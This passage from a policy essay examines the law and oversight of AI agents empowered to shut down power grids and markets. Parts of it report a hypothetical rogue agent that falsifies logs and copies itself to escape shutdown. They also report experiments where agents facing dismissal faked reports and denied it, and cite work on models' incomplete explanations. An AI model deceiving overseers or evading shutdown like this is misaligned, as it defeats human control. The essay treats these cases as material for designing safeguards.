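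This is probably the closest thing to an existing legal category for a shutdown agent, but the word "predetermined" is a problem because the case for an agent rests on emergencies that nobody described in advance. A utility might argue that the gate is the scheme, since its limits are predetermined, and that the agent is only one of its inputs. Regulators might not accept that, and even if they did, they could treat each new version of the model as a change that needs another review.

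A company needs nobody's permission to isolate its own computers, and it can let software do it. Its legal right to block outsiders is less certain. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a firm that was copying its users' profiles, and Perez reports that LinkedIn won only after more than five years of litigation.

In each case, the owner can hand over the act of stopping but stays responsible for it.

### Who pays for a wrongful stop

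People who lose money in a trading halt can rarely recover it from a US exchange, because exchanges are immune from damages for decisions they make as regulators. In 2013, a federal court in New York applied this rule to Nasdaq, after software faults disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook's shares. Nasdaq was immune from claims over its decision not to halt trading, but not from claims over how it designed and tested the software. Using an agent would make that distinction harder to apply, because the agent's decision to halt the market would follow directly from its design.

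Power companies' terms of service often exclude liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence. During the New York blackout of July 1977, for example, Con Edison's control room operator didn't cut off customers in time, although the state's power pool had urged it. A grocery company sued for spoiled food and lost business. The jury found Con Edison grossly negligent, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981.

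Customers have had less success claiming damages after deliberate shutoffs. A Californian sued PG&E for $2.5 billion on behalf of customers who lost power in the 2019 shutoffs, arguing that the company's poor maintenance had made the shutoffs necessary. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the case would interfere with the regulator's authority. The regulator can't award such damages either, so those customers had nowhere to claim them.

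Two cases from different states suggest that owners are more likely to pay for missed trips than for needless ones, though they don't establish a general rule. Such a difference would encourage owners to set the trip threshold too low. One remedy would be a fixed payment to every customer the agent disconnects, even when the trip was justified. This would cost more than paying only for needless trips, but it would avoid arguments about which trips were needless.

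In the European Union, a new directive on product liability is due to cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured in a blackout caused by a defective agent could then claim against its developer without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover a shop's lost sales, which are a much more common result of a blackout than injury.

### Perez's four questions

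Perez, a law professor, asks four questions about any means of stopping an AI system. The table applies them to an AI agent that shuts down shared infrastructure.

| Question | Perez's term | For an agent that can disconnect power lines |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | Technical affordances | The listed lines, and the harm that disconnecting each one would do |
| Who may stop it? | Interruption authority | The agent within its limits, and an operator beyond them |
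| On what evidence? | Epistemic triggers | The agent's estimate and an instrument reading |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Epistemic standing | The agent, operators, maintenance staff and perhaps the customers |

In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the track. The driver of the next train had to stop on hearing one explode. Gatekeepers and other staff likely to be near an obstruction also carried the charges, so a junior employee who knew of a danger could stop a train.

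Passengers have less power because, on current trains, pulling the alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little sign that anyone had noticed, and about 13 of them climbed down onto the track. An agent that can only recommend a shutdown also depends on someone else to act, so the control room should have to acknowledge each recommendation and give a decision.

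After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of each unit the authority to order one. This authority helps only if the operator understands the warning. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure, but staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The pressure came from a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

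### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez also studied real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions separately for the other 1,400. Rules fixed beforehand settled most disagreements, and Perez decided the cases that involved agents or physical harm. After Perez removed incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained.

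In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, accounted for 76 of the 241 stops. Agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 32.

Perez judged that a stop was available but not used in 340 of the 972 incidents. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to use or require it, or nobody had built the technology for it.

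| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The 80% figure can't be generalized to all AI, because the database records things that went wrong and so misses most stops that quietly prevented harm. The large number of legal gaps also depends on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for such content doesn't exist either. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, 5 needed correcting.

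The finding most applicable to infrastructure is that people often leave an available stop unused, as they did on the Somerville escalator. The finding that technology for stopping physical harm is scarce applies poorly, because many of the cases behind it involved cars, robots and chatbots, whereas power grids and exchanges already have equipment that can stop them. A grid is more likely to lack a timely decision by someone with the authority to make it.

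### When nobody has clear authority

Unclear authority can delay a shutdown even if the switch works. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) points out that the AI might copy itself elsewhere while the court was deciding.

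The paper's main example is deliberately moderate, because in a civilisation-wide emergency officials might ignore legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and feeds its owner false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Nobody has a full list of the agent's logins, so cancelling the known ones isn't enough. The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but might refuse or be hard to reach.

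Grid operators can disconnect a large customer within minutes to prevent a wider blackout. According to Colgan and colleagues, nobody can lawfully disconnect a customer that quickly on the basis of what its computers are doing. The authority to shut something down therefore depends on the reason as well as the equipment. An agent authorised to shed load to protect the grid would exceed that authority if it cut off a data centre to stop a rogue AI, and a gate that checked only the number of megawatts would still allow the disconnection.

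The federal government's emergency powers over electricity are also in dispute. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Energy Department has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep ageing coal plants open. In September 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled one of the department's orders, for a plant in Michigan. The court found that the department had defined an emergency so broadly that it could step in far more often than the law allows (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

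A month later, another emergency order let a power distributor direct large customers to use their backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). This could help prevent a blackout, but it would leave a rogue AI running. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection.

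Legal doubt increases *r*, the time a person needs to review a case in the earlier comparison of levels of authority. If operators need two minutes to understand an emergency and their lawyers need two hours to decide whether the operators may act, *r* is over two hours. Settling the legal question beforehand removes most of that delay. The law already gave the US Federal Aviation Administration the power to ground aircraft, so it could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the plane's second fatal crash in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause.

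Even with clear authority, officials would have to find the right building and deal with its backup power, both problems raised in the Brown paper. The paper also acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The EU AI Act is the most relevant of these to infrastructure. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* lists critical infrastructure among the eight sensitive areas where the Act can treat an AI system as high-risk. That area covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

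An agent that trips power lines would almost certainly qualify, but one that halts a stock exchange would not, at least under this heading. The Act's preamble also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so many agents that isolate computers would not qualify either.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Weakness for a shutdown agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and its provider and user keep the logs for at least six months | Real emergencies may be years apart |
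| Human oversight | People can override or reverse the system's decisions | Nothing here clearly requires approval before a trip |
| Stop function | People can halt the system "in a safe state" | Stopping the agent may leave equipment unprotected |
| Suspension | The user stops using the system if it has reason to think it presents a risk | The user decides whether there is a risk |
| Incident reports | The provider reports serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | A needless 15-minute power cut may not count |

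Perez points out that no public authority can press the stop button itself. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a system from the market or take it out of use, but this is slower. The Act's right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that an agent disconnects could not use it to ask why.

These duties don't apply yet. A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI built into regulated products as a safety component has until 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. The term "safety component" is used for both groups, but an agent that helps run a power grid falls under the December 2027 date. The news site Forkast attributes the delay mainly to a lack of regulators, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully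 designated theirs by June.

Systems already on the market by the deadline are generally exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A grid operator that installed an agent now could therefore run it for years without having to comply.

### What to record

An owner can keep better records than the law requires. Those records should allow someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the decision and rerun it.

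| Record | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every input, exactly as the agent received it | Whether the data were wrong or the agent misjudged them |
| The model version, instructions, settings and tools | Which agent made the decision, and how to rerun it |
| The agent's probability of an emergency | Whether its probabilities match what happens over many cases |
| The alternatives it considered, including waiting and smaller stops | Whether a less harmful action was available |
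| The gate's checks and any votes by other agents | Whether the safeguards worked |
| The time of each step, from the first unusual reading to restoration | Where the delays were, and whether a veto was realistic |
| Each alert, who received it and what they did | Whether people had a fair chance to step in |

The recorded times have to be precise. In Spain, plants at two substations in Badajoz disconnected 0.3 seconds apart, so a clock that was off by one second could have reversed their order in the record. NERC already requires recorders at important points on the grid to stay within two milliseconds of standard time.

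The agent must not be able to change these records, since the agent in the Brown example hid its activity by falsifying logs. Perez warns that cutting the power may also destroy or corrupt logs, so the recorder needs its own power supply and should be separate from any equipment the agent can stop.

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers may retire a version while that version's decisions are still under review. The contract should require the vendor to keep each version available for testing until the reviews of its decisions are complete.

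### Who reviews a trip

NERC's rules on relay misoperations are a good starting point for reviewing shutdowns. When a protection system opens a breaker on the high-voltage grid, its owner has 120 days to determine whether it misoperated. If it did and the owner can't find the cause, the owner must keep investigating at least once every two full calendar quarters. Within 60 days of finding a cause, the owner must either write a plan to correct the problem and consider whether the same fault could occur at its other sites, or explain why a correction is beyond its control or wouldn't improve reliability.

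For an agent, 120 days is too long, because whatever misled it could mislead it again the next day. A reasonable rule would require a preliminary finding within a few days and a person's approval for every shutdown until then. Checking other sites matters even more for agents than for relays, because every copy of an agent shares the same weaknesses.

EU trading firms must also assess themselves every year under RTS 6, the regulation that requires kill functionality. They review their algorithms, approval procedures and emergency plans, and stress-test their systems. The firm's risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. A yearly review can catch problems that no single trip reveals, such as an outdated list of permitted lines.

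In both systems, the company judges its own conduct. A utility that has just blacked out a district has an interest in calling the trip justified. California's utilities largely overlooked the harm of their shutoffs. An outside panel should therefore review every large trip and a random sample of the small ones. Perez recommends that outside evaluators of AI systems have enforceable rights to inspect models and test results, and the panel would need much the same access.

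People who object to a shutdown also need a quick answer. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to challenge a government order to shut down its AI. The government would then have five days to decide, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. This timetable suits a dangerous AI system better than a power cut, because customers would need their supply back long before the fifth day.

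Each year, the owner should publish the number of needless trips and the energy or trading time that customers lost. It should also publish how many missed trips reviewers found, how they looked for them, and how many requests the gate or an operator wrongly refused.

Reviewers should also check the agent's probabilities against what happened and publish the results. Suppose agents at many substations made 40 requests in a year and put the chance of an emergency at 25% each time. About ten of the emergencies should be real. If reviewers find only two, the probabilities were almost certainly too high, because if they were accurate, a result that low would occur only about one time in a thousand. The check can reveal a badly calibrated agent even if every request looked reasonable on its own.

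### Why missed trips are harder to audit

A missed shutdown is harder to review than a needless one, which happens at a known time and place and angers customers. When an agent fails to act, there may be no sign that it had a decision to make. If equipment fails an hour later, reviewers have to work out when the agent should have acted and whether acting would have helped.

A relay's failure to trip is easier to audit than an agent's failure to act. The short circuit still has to be cleared, so a backup relay or an operator opens a breaker, and that starts a review. NERC also requires owners of remedial action schemes to investigate when a scheme fails to operate as expected, which they can do because the conditions for its operation are set in advance. Reviewers have no such conditions for judging whether an agent should have acted in an unforeseen emergency.

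Reviewers who checked quiet periods at random would hardly ever find a shutdown that the agent should have triggered but didn't. Suppose an agent decides once a minute and should have acted in five of the 525,600 minutes in a year. A random sample of 1,000 minutes would have about a 1% chance of including any of the five. Reviewers would do better to start from signs of trouble, such as blackouts, damaged equipment, relay trips and emergency actions by operators, and then check whether the agent should have acted earlier.

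Comparing two separate searches can also help estimate roughly how many cases both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 missed trips in maintenance records, and another finds 10 in relay data, including 6 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's cases. If it also found half of all missed trips, there were 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because some emergencies are hard to see in either set of records.

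Reviewers then have to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted. In about 40% of incidents, the two models in Perez's study disagreed about whether a stop was feasible, and human experts may also disagree often. Knowing that a blackout followed can make the warning signs look more obvious than they were. To reduce this bias, reviewers should see only the data available at the time, with the case mixed in among similar ones that ended harmlessly.

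Perez's database catalogues harms, so it contains many missed shutdowns and few needless ones. An agent's log has the opposite problem because it records only the shutdowns that happened, including every needless one. An audit that used only one of these sources would push the trip threshold in the wrong direction.

### Asking the agent why it acted

If reviewers ask an agent why it tripped a line, it will usually give a plausible reason. But the model generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may leave out what determined the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions with hints about the answers added. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models have replaced that one, so the figure is out of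 date, but reviewers still can't assume that an explanation is complete.

An agent may also give a false explanation for a shutdown. Perez cites experiments in which AI agents facing dismissal from a simulated financial job faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when challenged. These tests were contrived, so they show only that such behaviour is possible. An agent that loses authority after each unnecessary shutdown would be under somewhat similar pressure.

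Rerunning the decision gives better evidence of why an agent acted than the agent's own explanation. Suppose an agent says it disconnected a line because of a pump alarm. Reviewers run the saved case 100 times with the alarm and 100 times without it. The agent asks to disconnect the line 92 times with the alarm and 90 times without it, so the alarm evidently made little difference. If removing a technician's message instead cuts the number to 15, the message was probably the real cause. Reviewers should also remove inputs in pairs, because when two alarms carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing.
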